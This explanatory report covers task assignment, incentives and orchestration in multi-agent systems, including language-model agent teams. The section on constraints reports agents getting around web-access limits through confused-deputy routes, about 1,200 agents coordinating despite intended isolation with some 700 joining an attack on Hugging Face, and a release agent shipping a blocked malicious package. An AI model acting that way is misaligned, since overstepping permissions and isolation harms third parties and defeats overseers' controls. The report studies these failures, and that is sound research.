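# Top-down and bottom-up alignment of autonomous agents: assigning tasks against designing incentives

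## What does it mean to align a group of agents from the top or from the bottom?

A multi-agent system is a collection of robots or programs that act in a shared setting, each making at least some of its own decisions. Examples include a fleet of delivery robots and a team of language-model agents that split a research question. Aligning such a system means getting its joint behaviour to serve the intent of its principal, the person or organisation the agents work for. Engineers do this in two broad ways. In the top-down approach, a central party breaks the goal into parts, assigns them to agents and limits what each agent may do. In the bottom-up approach, a designer sets what earns each agent a reward and how the agents interact, and the division of work emerges from the agents' choices. Many working systems mix the two. The terms also vary in meaning between fields, so two people who both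 praise "bottom-up" design may be praising different things.

### Two robots and two parcels

Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, each make one trip for one of two parcels, X or Y. A needs 10 minutes for X and 12 for Y. B needs 11 minutes for X and 30 for Y, perhaps because Y is up a ramp that B climbs badly. A delivered parcel is worth 50 to the principal, and each minute of robot time costs 1. If both robots set out for the same parcel, both spend time on the trip but only one parcel arrives.

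The system objective, G, is a number that scores the joint result by the principal's standard. Here G is the value delivered minus the total minutes the two robots spend, and it can take four values.

| A goes for | B goes for | Value delivered | Minutes (A + B) | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | 100 | 10 + 30 | 60 |
| Y | X | 100 | 12 + 11 | 77 |
| X | X | 50 | 10 + 11 | 29 |
| Y | Y | 50 | 12 + 30 | 8 |

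In the best outcome, A fetches the parcel that takes it longer. A loses 2 minutes by going for Y instead of X, but B saves 19 by going for X instead of Y, so the total falls by 17 minutes, from 77 to 60. Choosing the faster robot for each parcel would not produce this pairing, because A is faster at both. A dispatcher could order the pairing. A designer could also choose rewards that lead the robots to settle on it, or let them bid for X.

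### Agents, policies, rewards and equilibria

An agent, whether a robot or software, observes part of its surroundings and chooses actions in response. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which several copies of the company's Claude model search in parallel, and it defines an agent more narrowly, as a language model using tools autonomously in a loop. An agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed.

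Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, sets out the usual mathematical model of a cooperative team, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. At each step, every agent acts only on its own observations, and the team receives a single reward, R(s, **a**), which depends on the state s and the list **a** of everyone's actions. Agent i has a local policy, which maps its own history of actions and observations to an action or to probabilities over actions. Together, the local policies form the joint policy. If every agent could see the full state, the problem would reduce to an ordinary one with a single controller. When agents have only partial views, the problem is very hard even though no agent has a private interest, and finding the best joint policy takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case.

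An agent's reward, the number it learns from or tries to maximise, can differ from the team's. Wolpert and Tumer built a research programme at NASA on this difference, which they describe in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999). They call the function that rates the full system's history "world utility" and the function each agent pursues "private utility", and ask which private utilities will lead to high world utility when the agents pursue them well. World utility is set from outside the system. Their example is a capitalist economy, where an analyst may choose average gross domestic product as the measure even though the people in the economy pursue their own goals.

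The last basic term is equilibrium, a combination of behaviours from which no single agent gains by changing only its own. Suppose each robot must make a trip and its reward is minus its own minutes. Whatever the other robot does, A does better with X (10 against 12), and so does B (11 against 30). Both choose X, neither can gain by switching, and G is 29. An equilibrium is therefore stable but not necessarily good. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accordingly requires a cooperative mechanism both to leave any agent little to gain by deviating alone and to raise the collective objective. Stability can also keep communication down. Jang, Shin and Tsourdos (2017), in *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System*, choose it for robot swarms because a robot can change task just by announcing the change, without asking the others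 for permission.

### How every member can do its job and the group still fail

The robots that both fetch X did exactly what they were rewarded for. *Designing Incentives for Networked Multi-agent Systems* (Song, 2026) describes the same failure with drones that must spread out over a set of positions. Each drone minimises its own energy use, so several head for the same position and others stay empty.

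This happens even to agents that have no interests at stake, so selfishness does not explain it. In early versions of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent gave its subagents short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent looked into the 2021 automotive chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Each subagent interpreted its instruction reasonably, but the lead agent had not divided the work between them, and no subagent had the job of doing so.

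*Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) gives a more general argument for expecting this kind of failure. It assumes, generously, that a global specification captures the desired behaviour accurately. The designer usually cannot derive an agent's policy directly from that specification, so they first split it into individual specifications and then build a policy for each. Both steps are approximations. Better training can reduce the error in building the policies but not the error in the split, so a system can miss the global specification even when every agent meets its own. In the robot example, "be quick" is a sensible part of G, but G also depends on whether the second parcel arrives.

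*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for language models, and concludes that "alignment does not compose by default". In the study, single Claude models and teams of the same models worked on 12 tasks in which business results conflicted with ethics. The standard was the same for each member and for the group: the published constitution that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. With Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics. Human raters who did not know which consultancy proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals 0.38 for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, and the single models' proposals 0.72. The transcripts suggest that this happened because agents with a narrow role, such as financial projections, did their part without considering ethics, while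 agents with a broad role raised concerns.

The qualifier "by default" matters in that sentence because the effect varies by model and task. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks nearly closed, falling from 0.48 to about 0.05, but it persisted at full size in a task about recommending news articles. Models from OpenAI showed no general gap. A team's behaviour therefore can't be inferred from its members' test results, but the evidence doesn't establish that teams are usually worse.

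Agents' influence on one another can produce the same result. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that agents that each hold the aligned position when alone can collectively settle on the opposite one under pressure to conform. How much this shows depends on what "aligned" means. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that work on such opinion dynamics counts an agent as aligned when it follows its own default position, a rather thin notion, and that no study in this area establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. That seems right, but the studies do establish that passing a test alone does not guarantee that an agent will behave well in a group.

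### Control, incentives and design method

The phrase "top-down versus bottom-up" combines three questions. The first, about control, is who decides which agent does which task. The second, about incentives, is what each agent is rewarded for. The third, about design method, is whether the designer starts from the desired result for the whole system or from the rules for its individual agents. The answers often go together, but a system can be top-down in one respect and bottom-up in another.

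In the parcel example, control can rest with a dispatcher who sends A to Y, or with A, which chooses for itself. Anthropic's research system falls between these, since the lead agent assigns the subtasks and each subagent decides which searches to run. Central control lets one party compare all four rows of the table, but Amato notes that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two robots choosing between two parcels have four possible combinations, while ten robots choosing among ten parcels have ten billion.

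*Incentives.* Both robots might receive G as their reward, each might receive minus its own minutes, or neither might have a reward and both might just carry out orders. The designer's freedom to choose incentives depends on whose agents they are. Wolpert and Tumer stress that someone who builds the agents has their entire "psychology" available, and so doesn't need auctions or other devices to get honest answers from them. The people in Song's matching problems, who swap goods and invite their acquaintances to join, have preferences that no designer chose and that only they know.

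Language-model agents fall somewhere in between. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues for treating them more like employees. A subagent sees things that its supervisor does not, such as its own context window and its reasoning, and models in some experiments have pursued goals that nobody gave them. The paper borrows the term "agency loss" from economics for the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system actually does. (The paper also calls the supervising agent a principal. For clarity, "principal" here means only the person or organisation behind the system, and an "orchestrator" is a central program that splits a goal, assigns the parts and combines the results.) The argument is much weaker where agents have no hidden goals, since private information is harmless if everyone reports truthfully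 and wants the same thing, though such agents would still have duplicated the searches about semiconductors.

In their oldest technical sense in the field, "top-down" and "bottom-up" describe how a system is designed, regardless of who is in charge once it runs. Jang and colleagues first separate "orchestrated" task allocation, in which a negotiation or vote can leave some agents worse off for the sake of the whole, from "self-organised" allocation, in which each agent decides without negotiating. They then divide the *self-organised* systems into top-down and bottom-up ones. In top-down design, an engineer starts from the fraction of the swarm wanted on each task and derives the probabilities with which a robot should switch. In a made-up example, if robots on task 1 move to task 2 with probability 0.2 per step, and robots on task 2 move back with probability 0.3, the swarm settles at about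 60% on task 1 and 40% on task 2, because the flows then balance (0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.3). This is top-down because the engineer started from the split wanted across the whole swarm, even though no robot takes orders. In bottom-up design, the engineer writes the individual rule first, such as a threshold at which a robot changes task, and then has to work out what the swarm will do.

The most common arrangement in multi-agent reinforcement learning is mixed in another way. Amato calls it centralised training for decentralised execution. The training phase may use any information, including the other agents' policies and the true state of the world, but afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. Reward and training are therefore central, while control is local. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) surveys methods for training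 teams of language-model agents, including some with the reverse arrangement. In these teams, control is highly centralised in an orchestrator, which may have learned how to delegate from rewards.

| System | Who decides the allocation | What steers each agent | Where the design starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research system | Lead agent assigns subtasks; subagents choose searches | Mainly written instructions | The user's question |
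| Centralised training, decentralised execution (Amato) | Each agent | One reward shared by the team | The value of joint behaviour |
| Swarm with switching probabilities (Jang and colleagues) | Each robot | A fixed local policy | Fractions wanted across the swarm |
| Swarm with threshold rules (Jang and colleagues) | Each robot | A fixed local rule | The individual robot |
| Collective intelligence (Wolpert and Tumer) | Each agent | A private utility that the designer picks | World utility |

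The bottom row is hard to place on a single axis. Wolpert and Tumer's agents run themselves and learn from private rewards, which most people would call bottom-up. But the designer derives those rewards by working backwards from G, which Wolpert and Tumer call an "inverse problem", so the method is as top-down as a dispatcher's plan.

### Where the words come from

The terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" came to multi-agent systems from software engineering, where Niklaus Wirth wrote about stepwise refinement of programs in 1971. Crespi, Galstyan and Lerman applied them to agents in *Comparative analysis of top-down and bottom-up methodologies for multi-agent system design* (2005), and a fuller journal version, *Top-down vs bottom-up methodologies in multi-agent system design*, appeared in 2008. In their account, a top-down designer specifies the global state, first assumes that every component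 knows everything, and then decentralises the solution by replacing that knowledge with communication. A bottom-up designer specifies the components and lets the global behaviour emerge. Crespi and colleagues tried both methods on a load-balancing problem in robotics and found that they produce very similar solutions under certain assumptions about communication and the environment.

Machine ethics also uses the terms "top-down" and "bottom-up", but for where a single agent's values come from. Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial Morality*, distinguished top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches to making a machine act as if it were moral. Their *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) describes the top-down approach as encoding an ethical theory in software and using it to rank options, and the bottom-up approach as letting moral skill develop through learning or genetic algorithms. This distinction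 is a reasonable precursor to the contrast between rules and rewards, but it doesn't cover how tasks are divided among agents, and conclusions about hybrid approaches in machine ethics don't carry over to hybrid teams.

Later writers defined the terms differently again. In *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015), the top-down designer imposes an organisation, with norms that agents use to coordinate. *Governing Governance* (2017) uses "top-down governance" only for agents that nobody can control directly, so the centre has to rely on regulations and fines. Song likewise calls mechanism design top-down because a central designer writes the rules of interaction, such as an auction for the drones' positions. Song uses "bottom-up" only for cooperation that agents learn from repeated encounters.

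Song's usage is reasonable if the question is who writes the rules, but it hides the difference between prescribing actions and setting payoffs. That difference matters more for comparing ways to steer agents, so this report uses it to separate top-down from bottom-up alignment. Rauba and colleagues give a clear example of setting payoffs. An employer cannot see whether a gold miner works hard, but hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find, rather than a $500 one, from one third to two thirds. On a flat wage, the miner shirks and the employer can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the employer's expected profit to about $1,433, without the employer prescribing any action.

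By that test, an order sending A to parcel Y is top-down, and so is a constraint, such as a gate that keeps B off the ramp whatever B's reward. A charge for taking parcel X is bottom-up, even if the centre sets it, because A can still choose to pay it and take the parcel. An auction for X is also bottom-up, though less clearly, because the centre fixes the rule that turns bids into an allocation but the robots choose their bids.

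## How does an orchestrator turn an intent into assigned tasks?

In the parcel example, the best plan sends robot A to the parcel that takes it longer. To find that plan, a dispatcher must compare the possible pairings of robots and parcels, which gets much harder with many robots or with tasks that depend on one another. An orchestrator built on a language model must first turn its principal's request into a list of tasks.

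### The assignment problem

In the simplest case, each agent does one task and each task needs one agent. Let c_ij be the cost when agent i does task j, and let x_ij be 1 if the orchestrator gives task j to agent i and 0 if it doesn't. The orchestrator then has to

minimise Σ_i Σ_j c_ij x_ij, with Σ_j x_ij = 1 for every agent i and Σ_i x_ij = 1 for every task j.

The two conditions mean that every agent gets exactly one task and every task gets exactly one agent. In the parcel example, the cost is minutes of robot time. Every such assignment delivers both parcels, so the one that takes the fewest minutes also has the highest G. The best plan assigns A to Y and B to X, which takes 23 minutes and scores 77. A dispatcher that starts by giving A its quickest job, X, leaves Y for B, which takes 40 minutes in total and scores 60.

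Checking every pairing is easy for two robots, but ten robots and ten tasks have 3,628,800 one-to-one assignments. The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best one without checking them all. Subtracting a number from all of one robot's times, or from all the times for one task, lowers the total of every complete assignment by the same amount, so the best assignment stays the best. In the parcel example, subtracting 10 from A's times leaves 0 for X and 2 for Y, and subtracting 11 from B's leaves 0 and 19. Both robots now have their only zero at X, so they still conflict. Subtracting 2 from both times for Y leaves A with 0 and 0, and B with 0 and 17. A can now take Y and B can take X for a remaining total of zero. No remaining time is negative, so no assignment can have a lower total, and the amounts subtracted (10 + 11 + 2) add up to the 23 minutes of the best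 plan.

Larger problems need more rounds of adjustment, but for n agents and n tasks the work grows only as about n³. Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, ran the method on a 700 MHz Pentium III and solved problems with tens of robots in under a millisecond and problems with 300 robots in under a second. They concluded that designers of robot football teams, for instance, could replace their improvised methods with the optimal one.

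Many of those improvised methods were greedy, meaning that they repeatedly took the best remaining match. If each match has a utility (its quality minus its cost, never below zero), greedy assignment is guaranteed at least half of the best possible total. Each greedy choice can block at most two matches from the best assignment, one by using up the agent and one by using up the task, and neither was worth more than the match chosen. In the parcel example, greedy assignment gets 60 out of 77. If B could not climb the ramp, greedy assignment would get 40 out of 77, which is close to the guaranteed minimum. Gerkey and Matarić mention anecdotal evidence that greedy methods do extremely well on typical robot problems, so the practical loss is probably much smaller than half.

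"Optimal" here also means optimal for the estimates the dispatcher receives. If a robot's estimate leaves out the delay it causes by blocking a corridor, the Hungarian method will find the exact optimum for a total that omits that delay. Gerkey and Matarić warn that such omissions can be catastrophic, and a better algorithm would not fix them.

### Where exact answers run out

Gerkey and Matarić sort allocation problems by whether a robot can do several tasks at once, whether some tasks need several robots, and whether the dispatcher assigns only the current tasks or also plans ahead for later ones. The easiest of the eight combinations is the one in which each robot does one task at a time, each task needs one robot, and the dispatcher assigns only current tasks. Fairly small changes to this problem make it much harder.

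| Version of the parcel problem | How hard it is |
|---|---|
| One parcel per robot, all known at the start | Solvable exactly in about n³ steps |
| Parcels appear one by one, and the dispatcher can't reassign a robot | Without a forecast, no method can guarantee more than a third of the best total |
| More parcels than robots, so each robot needs a schedule | NP-hard |
| Some parcels need two or more robots to carry them | NP-hard |
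| Heavy parcels and schedules together | NP-hard |

When a problem is NP-hard, every known exact method can take impractically long as the problem grows. Assigning tasks to groups of robots, or coalitions, is hard because a group's value isn't the sum of its members' values. For example, two robots without a gripper are no better than one at a job that needs a gripper. Ten robots can split into groups in 115,975 ways, before any tasks are assigned. Engineers therefore accept good assignments that may not be optimal. For schedules, Gerkey and Matarić suggest assigning the first batch of tasks optimally, then giving each remaining task to the best robot as robots become free. For coalitions, they point to approximate methods that airlines use to schedule crews, which in the 1990s could handle problems with hundreds of rows in tens of seconds.

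All of this assumes that the tasks are independent, which *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* identifies as the main limit of the older classification. Sims (2022) lists the four cases of a later scheme: no dependencies, in-schedule dependencies, cross-schedule dependencies and complex dependencies. An in-schedule dependency means that the time or energy a robot needs for its next stop depends on where its last one was. A cross-schedule dependency means that one robot's best road depends on which roads the others take. With complex dependencies, the value of an assignment also depends on how someone breaks the job into tasks. Most requests to a language-model orchestrator are of this last kind, so solving the assignment problem is only part of its work.

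### Asking the agents: the Contract Net

An assignment method needs to know the cost of each agent doing each task, and the centre often doesn't have this information. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) proposed collecting it through a negotiation over each task. The computer that hands out a task is its manager, and the computer that carries it out is its contractor. These roles apply only to that task, so a computer can be the manager for one task and a contractor for another.

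Smith's example is a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. Some machines have processing power but no sensors, so they need signals from others.

1. *Announce.* Manager 25 broadcasts a short description of the task, the conditions for bidding (a sensor, and a position in area A), the details that a bid must contain and a deadline.
2. *Bid.* Each eligible sensor machine ranks the announcements it has received by the distance to the manager. Shortly before the deadline of the nearest one, it bids. Machine 42 sends its position and a list of its three sensors.
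3. *Award.* The manager picks a set of bidders that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors. Its award tells machine 42 to use two of its three sensors.
4. *Report.* The contractor sends interim results, if the manager wants them, and a final report. The manager can also end the contract early.

A bid lists the machine's location, its equipment and what else it needs to do the job, which the manager would otherwise have to track for every machine. In Smith's system, a bid also shows that the machine is idle, because only idle machines bid. A sensor machine selects a nearby manager to avoid communication problems, while the manager selects machines that give good coverage. Each can do this without information about how the other ranks its options.

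The manager learns much less when no machine replies, since every machine could be busy, unqualified or occupied with something it ranks higher. Smith therefore lets the manager ask for an immediate reply giving the reason. If all the machines are busy, the manager can wait and announce the task again. If none qualifies, repeating the announcement is pointless, and the manager should loosen the conditions. When a contractor fails, its manager can notice and offer the task to another machine. A contractor can also split its task and manage the parts, which creates a hierarchy that nobody designed in advance.

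The bids give the manager the information it needs, but it can still assign the parcels badly. Suppose it awards them one at a time to the fastest bidder. If it announces X first, A bids 10 minutes and B bids 11, so A wins, B is left with Y and G is 60. If it announces Y first, A wins with 12 minutes against 30, B takes X and G is 77. The bids are accurate in both cases, and only the order of the announcements differs. Gerkey and Matarić classify a later robot system that auctioned tasks this way as another greedy method. Smith also assumes that machines describe themselves honestly, which is reasonable when one designer has programmed them all.

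### What a language-model orchestrator does

Smith left it to the user to specify what each announcement should contain, but an orchestrator built on a language model writes the equivalent text itself. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach as plan-then-execute, in which a central planner turns the request into a graph of subtasks, and agents that stay inactive until called carry them out. The example below uses one of Anthropic's test questions for its research system, which was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The details of the plan are made up.

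The orchestrator first has to interpret the request. It must decide, for example, whether the user wants today's boards or those at the end of the last financial year, and whether to count directors who have announced their departure. It can ask the user, or it can choose a reading and state it. He et al. note that generated plans can miss the user's intent, leave out constraints that a specialist would take for granted, or contain invented facts. Any such mistake carries into all the later steps.

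The orchestrator then breaks the work into a graph of subtasks, where an arrow from one subtask to another means that the second needs the first's output. The graph can't contain loops, because a subtask that waited for its own result could never start. Here the first subtask is to get the list of companies. Several subtasks then use the list to look up the boards of ten companies each, and a final one merges their results. The lookups can run at the same time because they don't depend on one another, but none can start before the list exists, however many agents are available.

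Each node then needs a brief. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines a subagent's configuration as its role, the model that runs it, the tools it may use, and the local context or prompt that describes its subtask. A usable brief for one lookup would name the ten companies, give the relevant date, tell the subagent to prefer the companies' own filings to news articles, and ask for one row per director with a source. Anthropic's instruction to research the semiconductor shortage led to duplicated work because it lacked this level of detail.

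The orchestrator delegates every subtask whose inputs are ready and checks the results. It can easily catch a table that lists nine companies instead of ten, but it will notice that a complete table comes from last year's filings only if it compares dates or sends a second agent to check. When a check fails, the orchestrator can retry one subtask or replan. The prototype that He and colleagues built lets a user request a new version of the whole plan or of a selected part. For a partial revision, the planner receives only that part and the inputs and outputs it must preserve. This keeps irrelevant details out of the prompt and protects the rest of the plan, but the planner must rewrite the part without seeing the whole plan.

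Finally, the orchestrator combines the results. It has to resolve disagreements between sources and remove duplicate entries for people who sit on two boards, unless the user wants a count of seats. This is also the last step at which it can catch a misreading of the question.

### A deployed system and its successor

The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* describes Anthropic's 2025 research system, which follows this pattern and adds a separate subagent for citations. Anthropic reports that a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on its internal research evaluation. The team answered the question about board members, which the single agent failed to answer with sequential searches.

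The team also used more tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write and that providers charge for. According to Constellation Research, Anthropic reported that a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. Anthropic attributes the team's success mainly to its ability to use enough tokens on a problem. The 90.2% gain therefore reflects the combined effect of dividing the work and using more tokens. It also comes from broad questions with many independent directions, which suit a team best.

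The company next moved the plan out of the conversation and into a script. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a May 2026 feature of its programming tool in which Claude writes a script that runs tens to hundreds of subagents in parallel and checks their work. Trilogy AI's *Claude Code's Dynamic Workflows* gives the limits as 16 subagents at once and 1,000 in a run. Developers used the feature to translate Bun, a software project of hundreds of thousands of lines, into another programming language in eleven days, and 99.8% of the existing tests still passed. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) recommends the same approach for non-coding work.

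Anthropic's documentation distinguishes workflows from ordinary subagents by who holds the plan. With subagents, Claude decides turn by turn what to start next, and every result goes into a context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. With a workflow, the plan is code that a person can read and run again, so a principal can see what the agents are about to do or repeat a job in the same way. Workflows are somewhat less flexible, since a script can respond only to surprises that Claude has written code to handle.

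### Five decisions that training can improve

Developers can give an orchestrator written instructions on how to delegate. They can also train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the team does well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* divides orchestration into five decisions and searches a collection of 84 papers and systems, current to May 4, 2026, for methods of training each one.

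| Decision | Example of a trained method | What the survey found missing |
|---|---|---|
| When to spawn (start) an agent | Kimi's orchestrator, from the Chinese company Moonshot | An estimate of how the team would have done without the new agent |
| Whom to pick | Puppeteer, in which a central critic learns to judge the choice of agent | Evidence that this works with hundreds of agents |
| How to communicate | C3, which tries substitute messages to estimate how much one message contributed | A general account of which information is worth sending |
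| How to aggregate | M-GRPO, which trains a main agent to continue from its subagents' summaries | A way to weigh how certain each subagent's claims are |
| When to stop | None | Any method that trains the decision directly |

Learning when to start a subagent is difficult because each run shows only the outcome of the choice the orchestrator made. If it starts a subagent and the team succeeds, the subagent may have been essential or unnecessary, and finding out would require a run without it. Kimi's developers worked around this with temporary extra rewards for running agents in parallel and for finishing subtasks. As those rewards fade, a naively trained orchestrator can go back to doing everything alone, which the survey calls serial collapse. An orchestrator may also send nearly every task to one subagent that is only slightly better than the rest, so it learns little about the others.

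The most common way to train an orchestrator, and the one that takes the least compute, is to freeze the subagents and change only the orchestrator. Any improvement in the team must then come from the orchestrator's new behaviour. But frozen subagents can't get better at their own jobs, and training all the agents together is unstable unless the developers adjust for differences between them. Researchers also know little about how well orchestration learned with one team size carries over to another. Moonshot, for example, reported training with up to 100 subagents and later running up to 300.

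In principle, a system should continue as long as the next step is worth more than it costs. If another search would raise the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 84%, and a correct answer is worth $10, the search is worth running if it costs less than 40 cents. In practice, the systems in the survey stopped after a fixed number of steps or when an outside check confirmed the answer.

That gap began to close within weeks. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Coordination Adaptation via Structure-Guided Orchestration*, trained an orchestrator that at each step either calls an agent or chooses to stop. Its reward is accuracy minus a penalty for tokens used, so unnecessary steps lower it. A second learned component estimates which agents suit the task and which should pass work to each other, and the orchestrator can't choose options that this component rates as implausible. Across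 six benchmarks in coding, question answering and mathematics, the system did 8.42% better on average than other adaptive multi-agent systems, with 43.19% fewer tokens. The token reduction comes from the whole design, so it doesn't show how well the orchestrator decides when to stop. The benchmarks also consist of short, self-contained problems, whereas stopping matters most in long investigations, where each further step uses more compute and nobody knows how much is left to find.

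By May 2026, then, research had reached all five decisions, but no single method in the survey covered them all.

### SwarmBench: how well models orchestrate

Most benchmarks score only the final answer, so it is hard to tell whether a model orchestrated well or could have solved the problem alone. Gao and colleagues designed SwarmBench, released in August 2026, to isolate the orchestrator's contribution. The model under test cannot use tools or answer by itself, and it is shown only part of the task. It has to create subagents, assign each one a model from a fixed pool of six smaller models, and combine their work.

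The benchmark has eight tasks with 50 examples each. In the treasure hunt, for example, the orchestrator stays at the base of a hidden nine-by-nine map. It sends out fast scouts to collect keys and open chests, and slower carriers to bring the chests back. The team scores only for chests that reach the base.

Of the ten orchestrators tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 50.49 out of 100, and came first on six tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed with 43.51, and the smallest model, Qwen3-30B, came last with 25.15. Newer models have since overtaken the leaders, so the pattern across tasks will stay relevant longer than the ranking.

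| Task | GPT-5.4 as orchestrator | Best single model from the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | 82.97 | 31.56 |
| Downloading the right files | 87.84 | 45.66 |
| Questions about many long documents | 48.82 | 20.10 |
| Reviewing a paper from several angles | 77.17 | 68.56 |
| Finding the cause of a software failure | 10.00 | 3.19 |
| Treasure hunt | 10.33 | 2.13 |
| Writing a long survey | 48.19 | 33.43 |
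| Broad web search | 38.67 | 8.13 |

The single models in the table are small, while the team also benefits from GPT-5.4's own ability to break up a problem, which probably matters a great deal in mathematics. The two columns therefore don't isolate what a team adds to a given model. On four of the tasks, a fairer test used Claude Haiku 4.5 as both the orchestrator and the single agent, and let the single agent keep revising its answer until it had spent as much as the team. On long writing, the larger budget raised the single agent's score from 26.19 to 31.25, but the team scored 40.50. The team also did better on long documents and web search, though not on software failures. Extra spending therefore explains only part of the team's advantage. Even this comparison is imperfect, because only the team could call on five other models.

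Gao and colleagues also measured parallelism in two ways. The *parallelism rate* is the average number of subagents running at the same time, counting only the periods when at least one is running. The *parallelism gain* is the total time taken by all model and tool calls, divided by the elapsed time. Suppose an orchestrator plans for 10 minutes, runs three subagents side by side for 10 minutes, and then spends 10 minutes merging their results. The rate is 3, because only the middle 10 minutes count. The gain is only about 1.7, because the calls add up to 50 minutes and the whole process takes 30.

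The models' results differed in the same way. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate number of subagents. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the orchestrator arranges the work, including whether it avoids waiting and repetition. But their measure of gain doesn't account for repetition. Two subagents that run the same 10-minute search side by side produce a gain of 2, although one agent would have finished just as soon. One option the survey suggests is to compare the team's time with that of a single agent doing the whole job, which would show the wasted work.

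Orchestrators were weakest at combining results into one reliable answer, which is the only part of the work that the principal sees. A language model graded each orchestrator's decomposition, delegation and aggregation, and aggregation consistently scored lowest, especially for weaker models. A human grader's scores agreed fairly well with the language model's, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8.

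Gao and colleagues then gave the orchestrators notes drawn from earlier runs: workflow templates, short practical tips, and a profile of how well each model in the pool had performed on the task. With all three, GPT-5.4's score for software failures rose from 10.00 to 16.42, but its score for long documents hardly changed. The notes were partly specific to each task, and using those from the long-document task for web search cut Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 19.05 to 11.42. Removing the profiles lowered scores by an average of 2.49 points, compared with 1.75 for the tips and 1.22 for the templates. Before receiving the notes, the orchestrators had chosen subagents using descriptions that the researchers wrote from public information. Like Smith's managers, the orchestrators assigned work better when they had more information about which agents could do it, but that information came from the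 agents' past results instead of from bids.

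## What do constraints add, and how does intent get lost on the way down?

An orchestrator's brief works only if the agent reads it correctly and acts on it, and no brief lists everything the principal would object to. A constraint covers part of that gap. It is a limit on what an agent may do, enforced by something outside the agent's instructions and reward.

Suppose the principal wants robot B to stay off the ramp because it might tip over. The dispatcher could write that in B's instructions, deduct 10 points from B's reward for each climb, or shut a gate. The instruction works if B follows it. The deduction works as long as B gains less than 10 points by climbing. The gate works whatever B has understood and whatever it stands to gain, but it is also the least flexible, since it keeps B off the ramp even in an emergency when the principal would want B to take the risk.

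A message between agents can look like a constraint without being enforced. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) describes a software-release task in which the security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK" and the release agent shipped it anyway. Nothing in the system made the release depend on the security agent's verdict. A release tool that rejected packages marked "BLOCK" would have turned the message into a constraint.

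Constraints aren't sufficient either, because they prevent bad outcomes but don't ensure progress. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, treats them as "invariant goals", conditions that must always hold, such as never colliding. Reaching a destination is a "transient goal", which the agent can finish and set aside. A delivery robot could avoid hitting anyone by never leaving the depot, but then it wouldn't deliver any parcels.

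### Permissions and budgets

The simplest constraints are permissions, which determine which tools, files and accounts an agent can use, and budgets, which cap the time, money or computing it can use. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents with deployed language-model agents, including runaway loops and endless retries. A hard cap limits how much such a loop can use, but the job still doesn't get done.

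Permissions that are sensible for each agent can be unsafe in combination. Suppose one agent can read customer records but can't send email, and another can send email but can't read the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but the first can pass one to the second to send. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents with unachievable goals get around limits on web access. In some cases they did so through what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

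Isolation is another such limit, and putting agents in separate environments does not guarantee it. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated and coordinated during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

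### Traffic laws for robots

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) starts from a plan to put about 100 mobile robots in one Stanford building, with members of the department each programming their own. No single programmer could plan for all the robots, and robots that negotiated at every encounter would do little else. The paper proposes social laws, which the designers fix before the robots start. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, none will meet another head-on, and they won't need a controller or negotiation to avoid it. Each programmer gives up the option of driving on the left but can rely on every other robot to keep right.

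They tested the idea mathematically on a grid of n × n positions, where a robot can move to a neighbouring position or stay put. Their first law, for robots that can't sense one another, requires every robot to keep moving along one closed route that snakes through the whole grid. The robots never collide, but a robot may have to go around the entire grid to reach the position just behind it. On a 100 by 100 grid, that is nearly 10,000 steps.

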